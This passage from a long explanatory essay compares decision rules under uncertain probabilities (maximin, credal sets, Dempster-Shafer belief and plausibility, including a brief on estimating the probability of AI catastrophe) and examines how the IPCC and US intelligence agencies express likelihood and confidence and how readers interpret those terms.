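A stronger penalty moves the smooth rule towards maximin. Cubing the expected losses makes the precaution worth 39.8, still just short of its price of 40, and raising them to the fourth power makes it worth 42.1. The loss of 100 already includes how much the minister dreads the catastrophe, so the extra amount is a payment only for avoiding an unknown probability. It disappears when the risk is known to be 30 percent.

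Choosing a decision rule can therefore matter more than refining the range. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) gives the example of an investor who knows what several stocks would pay in each of three economic scenarios, but not which scenario will happen. Four stocks remain after the investor discards one that is never better than another. The stock that ranks first by its worst payoff ranks last by its best payoff, and the reverse is true of another stock.

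As with the cube factory, equal weights give different answers depending on how the investor describes the possibilities. In Denœux's example, a weight of one third on each scenario makes the fourth stock the best. But if the investor splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, equal weights on the four scenarios make the second stock the best. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that if a decision rule meets some plausible conditions, including one that rules out such effects, its choices depend only on each option's best and worst results. This supports the weighted rule for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, but it doesn't show how pessimistic to be.

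### Guessing the weights anyway

The philosopher John Broome thinks that a lack of firm probabilities is no reason to abandon expected value. Bradley and colleagues quote his advice on climate policy to "do your best with probabilities and values". They also report the opposing view that policy makers may reasonably refuse to fill gaps in the evidence with guesses, especially when much is at stake.

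That reply is less convincing given what the minister does instead. She hasn't guessed any weights, but by paying 40 she acts like someone who puts at least three-quarters of the weight on 50 percent, which is as strong a commitment as guessing the weights would be.

Her behaviour differs from that of a person with fixed weights only when she makes several choices. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays 100 if the catastrophe happens. Its lowest expected value is 10, so under maximin she will pay at most 10. A second ticket pays 100 if the catastrophe does not happen, and its lowest expected value is 50. If she considers the tickets separately, she values them at 60 in total, although together they are certain to pay 100.

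The philosopher Adam Elga argued from a similar case that credences should be precise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person will be offered two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Either bet alone has a lowest expected value of −10, so by maximin she refuses each one, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5.

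If she knows both bets are coming, she can avoid the mistake. When she makes the first choice, she can foresee that if she accepts the first bet, she will accept the second too, because it will turn a possible loss into a certain gain. Elga has acknowledged that some rules for credal sets forbid refusing both bets. Other defenders think refusing both is permissible. Planning ahead does not help two ministries that each consider one bet and don't know about the other. A government that uses maximin therefore has to look at its choices together, which is more work than agreeing on one probability and letting each ministry use it.

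### Where the set ends

The minister also has to explain why her set stops at 50 percent. Under maximin, she would decline the precaution if the upper end were 39 percent and buy it if the upper end were 41 percent. The same change would move an equally weighted average by only one point. If thin evidence can't justify a precise probability, it probably can't justify two precise endpoints either. She could put a range around each endpoint, but the ends of those ranges would raise the same problem.

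The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. Someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the Moon's gravity, but someone predicting tides can't. This is a good defence of sets as descriptions of what people believe. It is weaker when a decision depends on exactly where one endpoint lies, because the minister must then judge which probabilities to include, which can be as arbitrary as choosing weights.

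The problem becomes severe when evidence is scarce. If the set includes every probability consistent with the evidence, it may run from almost 0 to almost 100 percent for a catastrophe that has never happened. By maximin, the minister should then pay nearly 100 to prevent it, as if it were certain. Bradley and colleagues accept that such wide sets lead to excessive caution, and suggest including only reasonable probabilities rather than all possible ones.

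The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a way to do this in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes their example of three tennis matches. In the first, the observer knows that the players are equally good. In the second, she has never heard of either player. In the third, she knows that one is far better but not which one. She might give the player who serves first a 50 percent chance of winning in every match, but that figure is reliable only in the first.

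Gärdenfors and Sahlin would rank the possible probabilities by reliability, drop those below a threshold, and apply maximin to the rest. The remaining set might run from 45 to 55 percent in the first match and would be much wider in the second. The method requires only a ranking, which is easier to supply than numerical weights. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed letting it depend on how much is at stake.

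A set that is too wide also prevents learning. Suppose a warning sign is twice as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign doubles the odds, so a range of 10 to 50 percent becomes roughly 18 to 67 percent. But a range of 0 to 100 percent stays the same however many signs appear, because doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero and a certainty can't rise. The statistician Peter Walley thought this an appropriate result for complete ignorance and recommended starting with a slightly narrower set. With a range of 1 to 99 percent, evidence that multiplied the odds by 100 would raise the lower end to about 50 percent.

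Good forecasts are also harder to reward when they are sets of probabilities. The Brier score encourages honesty because a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her real credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites proofs that no numerical score for credal sets can have this property in full. A forecasting tournament that accepted sets therefore could not give every forecaster an incentive to report the set she really holds.

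### When the precaution could cause a catastrophe

So far the precaution has been safe, so caution has meant buying it. Suppose instead that it is an untested scheme for cooling the planet, which might itself cause an equally bad catastrophe. The minister's set contains two views:

| | Risk without the scheme | Risk with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First view | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Second view | 10 percent | 50 percent |

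The worst expected loss is 50 with or without the scheme, so maximin gives a tie. Even a trivial cost would then be enough to reject the scheme. A minister who averaged the two views with equal weights would also face a tie, but she could use evidence too weak to rule out either view. If that evidence raised her weight on the first view to 55 percent, the average risk would be 32 percent without the scheme and 28 percent with it. A minister using maximin couldn't use this evidence unless it changed which probabilities belong in the set.

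Some people who hold credal sets avoid maximin and prefer one option to another only if every member of the set agrees. In this case they have no preference. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes this from indifference. If the minister were indifferent, making the scheme slightly cheaper would lead her to prefer it, but if she is undecided, it may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the ability to represent indecision as an advantage of credal sets, in reply to critics who complain of paralysis. Credal sets do describe her indecision well, but if she does nothing, she will have chosen by default to leave the planet alone, which is one of her two options.

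Maximin also, strangely, ranks tossing a fair coin above choosing either option directly, because the toss gives the minister a risk of 30 percent on both views. Once the coin has landed, she again faces a worst case of 50 percent, so by the same rule a second toss is better than following the first. She benefits from the coin only if she commits to the result beforehand.

### Belief and Plausibility

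In a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn proposes supplementing p(doom), a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, with separate measures of the evidence for and against catastrophe. The brief uses *Dempster-Shafer theory*, which grew out of work by the statistician Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. An expert divides a total of 1 among certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I.

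The die with three unseen faces has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for a star. Two experts can have the same probability of catastrophe for very different reasons:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17 percent | 67 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
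| First expert: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| Second expert: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1 percent | 99.7 percent | 25 percent | 49.9 percent |

Two experts can both report a 25 percent probability of catastrophe for different reasons. One thinks she knows what there is to know, and that catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The other knows almost nothing, and the little evidence she has counts three to one against catastrophe. A minister who hears only "25 percent" from each can't tell these two positions apart.

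Whether she should treat them differently depends on her decision rule. If she uses the probability of 25 percent, the expected loss is 25 in both cases and she declines a precaution that costs 40. If she treats Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a set and uses maximin, she still declines with the first expert but would pay up to 99.7 with the second. With the second expert, a weight of 1/2 on the worst case would also be enough to make her buy the precaution. Belief and Plausibility therefore change her choice only when combined with a rule that penalizes ignorance. Shafer's 1976 book had no such rule, according to Denœux, and most later proposals combine expected utility with rules like maximin, so the disputes about credal sets apply here too. Lohn expects that high Plausibility may motivate more aggressive policies, but a little-known danger from the policy itself would also have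 a high Plausibility.

The last column of the table raises a problem even for a minister who wants only an average. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance and bases the probability on the ratio of evidence for catastrophe to evidence against it. If the minister instead splits the second expert's ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, the probability is 49.9 percent and she should buy the precaution. The formula also gives extreme results when all the evidence is on one side. An expert with a little evidence for catastrophe and none against, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99], would have a probability of 100 percent.

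The triplets are more useful for deciding what to investigate. The second expert's 25 percent rests on so little that raising C from 0.001 to 0.003 would double it, while the same change would hardly affect the first expert's figure. But high ignorance does not show that a year of research would reduce it. To judge that, the minister needs to know how large a revision to expect by a certain date.

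Asking separately about evidence for and against may also reveal what a dispute is about. Lohn notes that in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics' probability was 0.001 and the concerned group's was 0.25. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce these figures. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a possibility, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

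### Combining experts who conflict

Dempster-Shafer theory has a method for combining independent sources. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to certainty that none will occur, they agree on catastrophe to the extent of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety to the extent of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the other figures by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance:

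| What the experts' other 85 and 80 percent mean | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2 percent | 4.2 percent |
| No catastrophe | Yager | 3 percent | 32 percent |
| Ignorance | Either | 32 percent | 100 percent |

A minister who used maximin and could buy the precaution for 20 would decline it in the first row and buy it in the other two. Both rules treat each expert as a source of new evidence, so none of these results is an average of the experts' views. If the two experts have read the same articles, the rules count that evidence twice. For such cases, Lohn recommends a form of geometric averaging, which gives a result between the two opinions.

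Dempster's rule can give absurd answers when the sources it combines conflict severely. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent certain that a patient has meningitis and gives 1 percent to a brain tumour. A second doctor is 99 percent certain of concussion and also gives 1 percent to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the rest as conflict and makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

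Bayes' rule would give much the same result if two independent sources each completely excluded the other's diagnosis, so the doctors' overconfidence is partly to blame. When an expert is not fully reliable, Lohn reduces the expert's figures and assigns the difference to ignorance. If each doctor is 90 percent reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of about 47 percent each and the tumour about 1 percent. This adjustment works well here, but the answer now depends heavily on how reliable the analyst thinks each doctor is. Doctors' records can help her judge this, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

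## The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales

A report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) may describe an outcome as "likely (medium confidence)". "Likely" means a probability of 66 to 100 percent, with no weights on the values within that range, much like a credal set. "Medium confidence" is a separate rating of the evidence. The IPCC's guidance doesn't explain how a decision-maker should combine the two.

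### Two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the rules that authors still follow. The *likelihood* scale ties verbal terms to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100 percent |
| Extremely likely | 95 to 100 percent |
| Very likely | 90 to 100 percent |
| Likely | 66 to 100 percent |
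| More likely than not | Above 50 percent |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66 percent |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33 percent |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10 percent |
| Extremely unlikely | 0 to 5 percent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1 percent |

The terms overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 99.5 percent is both "likely" and "virtually certain". The bottom of the scale is coarse for catastrophes, since "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in 150 and one in a billion. Authors with enough information may instead give a narrower range or a full distribution. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer this, but Bradley and colleagues report that authors rarely print full distributions.

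The *confidence* scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence tends to be highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, but no formula converts the two ratings into a level. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean that a finding has an 80 or 90 percent chance of being true.

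Authors may leave out the confidence level next to a likelihood if their confidence is high or very high. "Likely" on its own therefore indicates more confidence than "likely (medium confidence)", but a reader who doesn't know the rule could easily think the longer statement is better supported.

Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance about an event, in the way that people give 50 percent for the untested coin. Authors who know very little should describe the evidence and agreement and give no probability. If they know the direction or rough size of a change, they can add a confidence level. They should state the likelihood of an event only if their confidence is high or very high. In practice, they also state likelihoods when their confidence is only medium.

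### From 2000 to the seventh assessment

Only the working group on physical science used special terms for uncertainty in the IPCC's first report, in 1990, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment, and each chapter team adapted it. New guidance for the fourth assessment let the working groups choose among several approaches. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the physical science group mostly used likelihoods, while the group on impacts used both likelihoods and confidence levels. The group on cutting emissions described only evidence and agreement.

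At that time, confidence levels were defined by numbers. "High confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so readers had to distinguish two probability scales. In 2010 an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, recommended that all three IPCC working groups describe evidence and agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues adopted this recommendation and removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

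The sixth assessment kept the 2010 rules, and the seventh appears to be keeping them so far. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which the organisers of a February 2026 workshop wrote to brief participants, still refers authors to the 2010 guidance for confidence statements. The document, which the IPCC has not endorsed, also mentions that a review of the IPCC's procedures is due, so the rules could change before the main reports appear.

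### Climate sensitivity and the Atlantic current

*Equilibrium climate sensitivity* is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. Bradley and colleagues quote the IPCC's findings on it from 2013, and the philosopher Margherita Harris, in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, gives those from 2021:

| Year | Finding | Probability | Confidence |
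|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Likely 1.5 to 4.5 °C | At least 66 percent | High |
| 2013 | Extremely unlikely below 1 °C | At most 5 percent | High |
| 2013 | Very unlikely above 6 °C | At most 10 percent | Medium |
| 2021 | Likely 2.5 to 4 °C | At least 66 percent | High |
| 2021 | Very likely 2 to 5 °C | At least 90 percent | Medium for the upper end |

The first finding leaves a probability of up to 34 percent for values outside 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and all of it could lie above 6 °C. A planner worried about extreme warming can therefore take two upper limits on the probability of a value above 6 °C from the 2013 report: 34 percent with high confidence, or 10 percent with medium confidence. These limits are compatible because any probability below 10 percent is also below 34 percent.

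The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C had already appeared in the 1990 report. After two decades of research the range was the same, but much more evidence supported it. Of the two scales, only the confidence scale can show that change. By 2021 the likely range was half as wide. IPCC authors had by then combined evidence from physical processes, temperature records and ancient climates, while earlier teams had relied mainly on climate models.

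The IPCC has been less consistent about a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. In 2013 it called a collapse this century "very unlikely" and gave no confidence level, which implies high or very high confidence. In its 2019 report on the oceans, it kept "very unlikely" but added "medium confidence". In 2021 it expressed medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would happen before 2100, but gave no likelihood.

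A minister who wanted the probability of a collapse thus got an upper limit of 10 percent in 2013, the same limit with weaker support in 2019, and no numerical limit in 2021. She can't calculate an expected loss from the 2021 statement, because medium confidence isn't a probability. The 2021 report did say that a collapse would very likely shift tropical rain belts and dry out Europe. This follows the 2010 guidance, which suggests rating a severe effect separately from its cause when authors know little about the cause.

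Authors can also leave out a danger. According to *Uncertainty*, they didn't assess how much faster the polar ice sheets might start to flow into the sea for the fourth assessment, though they noted the omission. A levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea levels would have been lower than one built for the upper end. Mastrandrea and colleagues later encouraged authors to report on unlikely extremes, with numbers if possible and in words if not.

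### Wider intervals, higher confidence

Suppose a planner should act if an event has a probability above 60 percent. If the IPCC calls the event "likely", she should act, because every value from 66 to 100 percent is above her threshold. If the IPCC calls it "likely (medium confidence)", the range is the same but the evidence is weaker. She could ignore the confidence level, but then it doesn't affect any decision. She could lower the probability to allow for the weaker evidence, but she cannot tell by how much.

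Most of the decision rules that Bradley and colleagues review would need numerical weights, but the IPCC only ranks its confidence levels. High confidence is higher than medium by an unspecified amount. Bradley and colleagues therefore look for a method that needs only the ranking, and illustrate it with the chance of rain tomorrow.

Forecasters begin with every possible probability of rain and sort the values by how plausible they are. The most plausible values, from 40 to 60 percent, form the innermost set. Adding the next most plausible gives a larger set that contains the first, and so on outwards:

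| Set | Probability of rain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innermost | 40 to 60 percent | Lowest |
| Second | 30 to 70 percent | Higher |
| Third | 10 to 90 percent | Higher still |
| All values | 0 to 100 percent | Complete, but useless |

A claim about the probability has a given level of confidence if it is true for every value in the corresponding set. "Rain has at least a 30 percent chance" is true throughout the second set but not the third. The forecasters can become more confident without new evidence by making a weaker claim.

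For a quantity such as climate sensitivity, each member of a set is a probability distribution over possible temperatures. Bradley and colleagues construct five distributions to match the 2013 findings. They label the inner set of two medium confidence and the full set of five high confidence.

| Climate sensitivity | Medium confidence (two curves) | High confidence (five curves) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 °C | 0 to 10 percent | 0 to 20 percent |
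| Below 1 °C | 0 to 1 percent | 0 to 5 percent |

The IPCC published the medium-confidence figure for values above 6 °C and the high-confidence figure for values below 1 °C. The other two entries come from the invented curves, and different curves would fit the published findings equally well. The 20 percent is therefore only an illustration, but the 34 percent limit follows from the findings.

Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC gave probabilities for the same outcome at two confidence levels. They recommend giving both where the evidence allows. IPCC authors now have to choose between a narrow interval with less confidence and a wide one with more, and the guidance doesn't cover how to choose.

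### Higher stakes, wider sets

Brian Hill, one of the three authors, proposed in 2013 that the interval a planner uses should depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a family can hire a marquee for $65 to protect a picnic worth $100 from rain, and a festival can hire one for $65,000 to protect takings of $100,000. If the value of each outcome is proportional to the money, expected utility and maximin both treat the two cases alike. Under maximin, both should do without the marquee if they both use a range of 40 to 60 percent for the probability of rain, and both should hire one if they use a range of 30 to 70 percent.

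Under Hill's rule, the family can use the narrow set. Its worst expected loss is $60, so it doesn't spend the $65. The festival has more at stake and needs more confidence, so it uses the wider set. Its worst expected loss is $70,000, so it hires the marquee. Bradley and colleagues make the same point by comparing someone who boards a bus without a ticket to a government that builds a nuclear plant near a town. Both might face a small, poorly known chance of a bad outcome, but it seems reasonable for the government to be more careful.

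The rule shows what "medium confidence" could add for a minister. Suppose that carbon dioxide will double, that a climate sensitivity above 6 °C would then cause a loss of 100, and that a precaution costing 15 would prevent the loss. The worst expected loss is 10 with the medium-confidence set, so she declines the precaution, but 20 with the high-confidence set, so she pays for it. She can tell from "very unlikely (medium confidence)" that the limit of 10 percent may not be safe enough for a decision this large. She still needs the limit that goes with high confidence, which the IPCC report doesn't state directly.

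Under Hill's rule, scientists sort the probabilities and governments decide how much confidence a decision requires. When scientists instead publish a single set of probabilities for use with maximin, they influence how cautious the decision will be. Bradley and colleagues therefore want policymakers to tell the IPCC early in its process which confidence levels they need.

A defender of expected utility could reply that the calculation already includes the stakes. If losing $100,000 would ruin the festival, its organisers should count that loss as more than a thousand times as bad as the family's, and then they need no special rule. Hill's rule can also give different answers depending on how a decision is divided. A thousand families picnicking in the same town would all go without a marquee, while a company insuring all thousand picnics might hire one for each, even though the weather and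 the total costs are the same.

Nested sets have another consequence that Bradley and colleagues expect some people to find implausible. If one team reports with high confidence that low rainfall is likely, and another reports with high confidence that low temperatures are likely, the two reports taken together must also have high confidence. Adding more such reports never lowers confidence, although a longer list is usually more likely to contain a mistake. The rule doesn't imply that low rainfall and low temperatures are likely to occur together, since two events that each have a probability of 66 percent could have a joint probability as low as 32 percent. The teams may also mean different things by "high". Bradley and colleagues think that the IPCC would need a common standard for confidence, and nobody has yet developed one.

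### What would the sets contain?

Harris doubts that anyone can develop this standard, because Bradley and colleagues don't specify what kind of probability goes into the sets. She considers two possibilities.

If the probabilities are chances, each curve is a hypothesis about an objective distribution, and confidence could be the authors' credence that the set contains the right curve. Harris accepts that this makes sense for some problems, but not for climate sensitivity. The published curves for climate sensitivity are wide mainly because scientists lack data and have to make assumptions, not because the climate behaves randomly. Many of the studies use Monte Carlo simulation with input distributions that the researchers openly describe as subjective.

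If the probabilities are credences, each curve is an opinion that someone could reasonably hold after considering all the evidence. Harris calls this reading more plausible, but the IPCC would then need a collection of such curves, and hardly any exist. In 2020 a group led by the climate scientist Steven Sherwood published one of the few attempts to combine the lines of evidence on climate sensitivity into a single distribution. Scientists know much less about the probabilities for monsoon or hurricane rainfall.

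Even with enough curves, authors would have to rank them. Two curves may differ because their authors started with different *prior* distributions, held before seeing the data, or disagreed about whether two lines of evidence were independent. Harris knows of no principled way to decide which curve is more plausible when both fit the evidence. Every curve already takes all the evidence into account, so the larger set cannot have more evidence behind it, although Bradley and colleagues suggest that it does when they compare confidence to the "weight of evidence".

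The authors could instead rank the curves in published studies. But most of those studies use only part of the evidence, so their curves don't represent anyone's overall opinion. Harris concludes that intervals drawn from them would be arbitrary.

Her objection is most damaging to the full procedure, in which a team lists distributions and sorts them. A team could skip the list and say that it is fairly sure the probability is below 10 percent and much surer that it is below 20. It would still have to explain what "surer" means. It could mean that the team would be surprised if another decade of research moved its estimate above 20 percent. The confidence level would then describe how resilient the estimate is, and the team could state it with a date and a number.

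### Are the likelihoods probabilities?

The likelihoods raise a similar problem. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, finds that authors draw on two kinds of statistics to arrive at a word such as "likely". A Bayesian study updates a prior distribution with data and reports an interval that contains the true value with a probability of, say, 90 percent. A classical study reports a 90 percent *confidence interval*, which is unrelated to the IPCC's confidence levels. If researchers repeated the study many times, 90 percent of their intervals would contain the true value. That percentage describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that one particular interval is right.

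IPCC authors sometimes combine Bayesian and classical intervals into a single range. To estimate how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019, they used a Bayesian interval of 0.89 to 1.17 °C, a classical one of 0.92 to 1.30 °C and a third of 0.94 to 1.22 °C. They reported a range that covers all three, 0.8 to 1.3 °C, and called it "likely".

Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score from 0 to 1 for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the best method available. This lets the IPCC summarise studies without settling disputes between statisticians, but it makes the numbers risky to use in calculating expected loss. The risk is lower for some findings, such as the 2013 estimates of climate sensitivity. These came from Bayesian studies, so a planner has more reason to treat them as probabilities, although the IPCC's authors may not have shared the priors used in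 those studies.

The likelihoods also include some of the doubt that confidence levels are supposed to express. In 2013, studies supported a rating of "very likely" for the claim that greenhouse gases had caused 0.5 to 1.3 °C of warming since 1951. The IPCC lowered the rating to "likely" to allow for sources of error that the studies had missed. In other cases, it leaves the likelihood unchanged and assigns a lower confidence level instead.

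Dethier suggests that authors lower a claim's likelihood if they have good reason to think that correcting a flaw would weaken the support for the claim, and lower their confidence if they don't know which way the correction would go. This matches the rule that the expected revision to an estimate should be zero, since authors should already have included any correction whose direction they can predict.

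### How authors use the scales

In practice, the IPCC seldom gives policymakers a likelihood. It published three special reports in 2018 and 2019, on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. Confidence levels made up 79, 94 and 98.5 percent of the uncertainty terms in their summaries for policymakers. A minister who reads that a finding has "high confidence" learns that the evidence is good, but she usually has no probability to compare with the threshold for taking a precaution.

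Findings with low confidence were fairly common in the chapters of these reports but almost absent from the summaries. In interviews, authors said that space was short and that governments ask why a summary should include something the authors are unsure of. Leaving these findings out is reasonable for most topics, but it can hide the dangers that scientists understand least. A severe danger may justify a precaution or more research even when the evidence for it is limited.

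Authors also disagreed about what the scales mean. Most of those interviewed saw likelihood as a model's result and confidence as their own judgement of that result, but one thought "very likely" and "very confident" meant much the same. Some added the terms only after they had written the text, and several blamed inconsistencies on a lack of time. Authors sometimes accidentally used "likely" in its everyday sense.

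The terms also matter in negotiations, because governments approve the summaries line by line. According to *Uncertainty*, Saudi Arabian delegates at the 2021 meeting repeatedly challenged wording that didn't use the official terms, including the statement that human influence has "unequivocally" warmed the planet. German delegates argued that established facts need no such terms. The 2010 guidance supports the German position, since it allows authors to state findings with overwhelming evidence as plain facts.

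### Separate sentences in US intelligence reports

US intelligence analysts also report both likelihood and confidence. To avoid confusion, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires that analysts who state a confidence level "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. Analysts therefore cannot write "likely (medium confidence)", but they may give the same information in two neighbouring sentences.

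The rule followed complaints from senior officials that the combined statements were hard to understand. In a research note written around 2019 and later released under a freedom of information request, the National Intelligence University (2024) gives two imaginary forecasts. It considers it plausible for analysts to have moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical for them to have low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade.

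An analyst who averages over her doubts would agree. Suppose an invasion is 97 percent likely if a source is telling the truth and 10 percent likely if not, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the source is telling the truth. Her probability should be 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 10 = 53.5 percent, which is a "roughly even chance" on the directive's scale. If she writes "almost certainly" and adds "low confidence", she has left her doubts about the source out of the probability and expects the reader to adjust for them.

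The second forecast would make sense with nested sets, because the narrow interval near 100 percent would belong to the lowest confidence level and much wider intervals to the higher ones. A general could use the narrow interval to decide whether to cancel a dinner, but would need a wider one to decide whether to launch an attack. This reading works only if the analysts also supply the wider intervals, which neither the directive nor the IPCC's guidance requires.

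Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences did not end the confusion. Agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in late 2018, and the National Intelligence University noted an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most reports. The same evidence affects both ratings, so analysts find it hard to say what the confidence rating adds. The note leaves open whether to improve, replace or keep the confidence levels, and calls for more research before anyone decides.

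The two organisations also attach different numbers to the same words. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent in a US intelligence report and 66 to 100 percent in an IPCC report. A probability of 60 percent is therefore "likely" in the intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in the IPCC report.

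## How readers interpret ranges and confidence levels

A probability term or confidence level helps a minister only if she reads it as intended. Experiments show that many readers don't, especially at the ends of the scale, where findings about catastrophes usually lie.

### What people take "very unlikely" to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best guess at the probability the authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values it might have. One group saw only the sentences, while another could open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. Few people gave ranges that fitted inside the official ones:

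| Term | Official range | Fitted, without the table | Fitted, with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90 percent | 3 percent | 6 percent |
| Likely | Above 66 percent | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Unlikely | Below 33 percent | 9 percent | 24 percent |
| Very unlikely | Below 10 percent | 5 percent | 8 percent |

This test is strict, since someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 90 percent fails it. But even with the table available, 52 percent of readers gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10 percent. One of the three sentences using that term was about an abrupt change in the Atlantic overturning circulation. Many readers may have seen a substantial risk in a finding that scientists meant as fairly reassuring.

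*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses for the study. Each person read eight IPCC sentences. One condition followed the IPCC's practice of printing the numbers in a separate table, and the other put them in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

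| Term | Estimates in the official range, separate table | Estimates in the official range, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16 percent | 32 percent |
| Unlikely | 37 percent | 43 percent |
| Likely | 38 percent | 48 percent |
| Very likely | 19 percent | 37 percent |

Adding the numbers roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms, but about two-thirds of the estimates for "very unlikely" still fell outside the range printed beside it. Budescu told SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that people may have let their own opinion of the events affect their answers. If so, some of them understood the sentence but didn't believe it.

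Budescu also recommends redefining the terms to match everyday usage. He and his colleagues derived new thresholds from American readers' answers and applied them to the Australian and British samples, where the share of correct readings rose from 26 to about 40 percent. Part of this gain is expected because the new ranges for the extreme terms are wider and so easier to hit. Widening "very unlikely" would also make it even less useful for describing the probability of catastrophes.

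### How IPCC authors read their own scales

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were working on IPCC reports in 2018. The survey was opened by 346 people, though many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81 percent said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, but only 16 answered, so that figure is rough. The share was 53 percent among social scientists and 50 percent among engineers.

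The experts also gave the range of probabilities that they thought best represented four combinations of terms:

| Statement | Answers that fitted the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50 percent |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18 percent |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42 percent |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20 percent |

Each expert saw every combination twice, once alone and once in an IPCC sentence. For 29 percent of the 111 experts who named a single discipline, none of the eight ranges they gave fitted the guidance.

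Seeing "medium confidence" led the experts to give ranges about 3 percentage points wider, with both ends closer to 50 percent, although the official ranges don't depend on the confidence level. Their adjustment is still reasonable for someone who averages over her doubts, like the intelligence analyst who isn't sure of her source. But weak evidence may be counted twice, because IPCC authors sometimes lower a likelihood to allow for it, and a reader who sees "medium confidence" may then lower the likelihood again.

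Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it fitted inside the official range, which a wide answer is less likely to do. Because the experts' wider answers were less accurate by this measure, they think the result conflicts with the proposal by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill that wider intervals deserve more confidence. But an expert who extended "very unlikely (medium confidence)" to 20 percent may have been giving the limit she could state with high confidence, which is the figure Bradley and his co-authors want reports to include.

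### Whether a range costs trust

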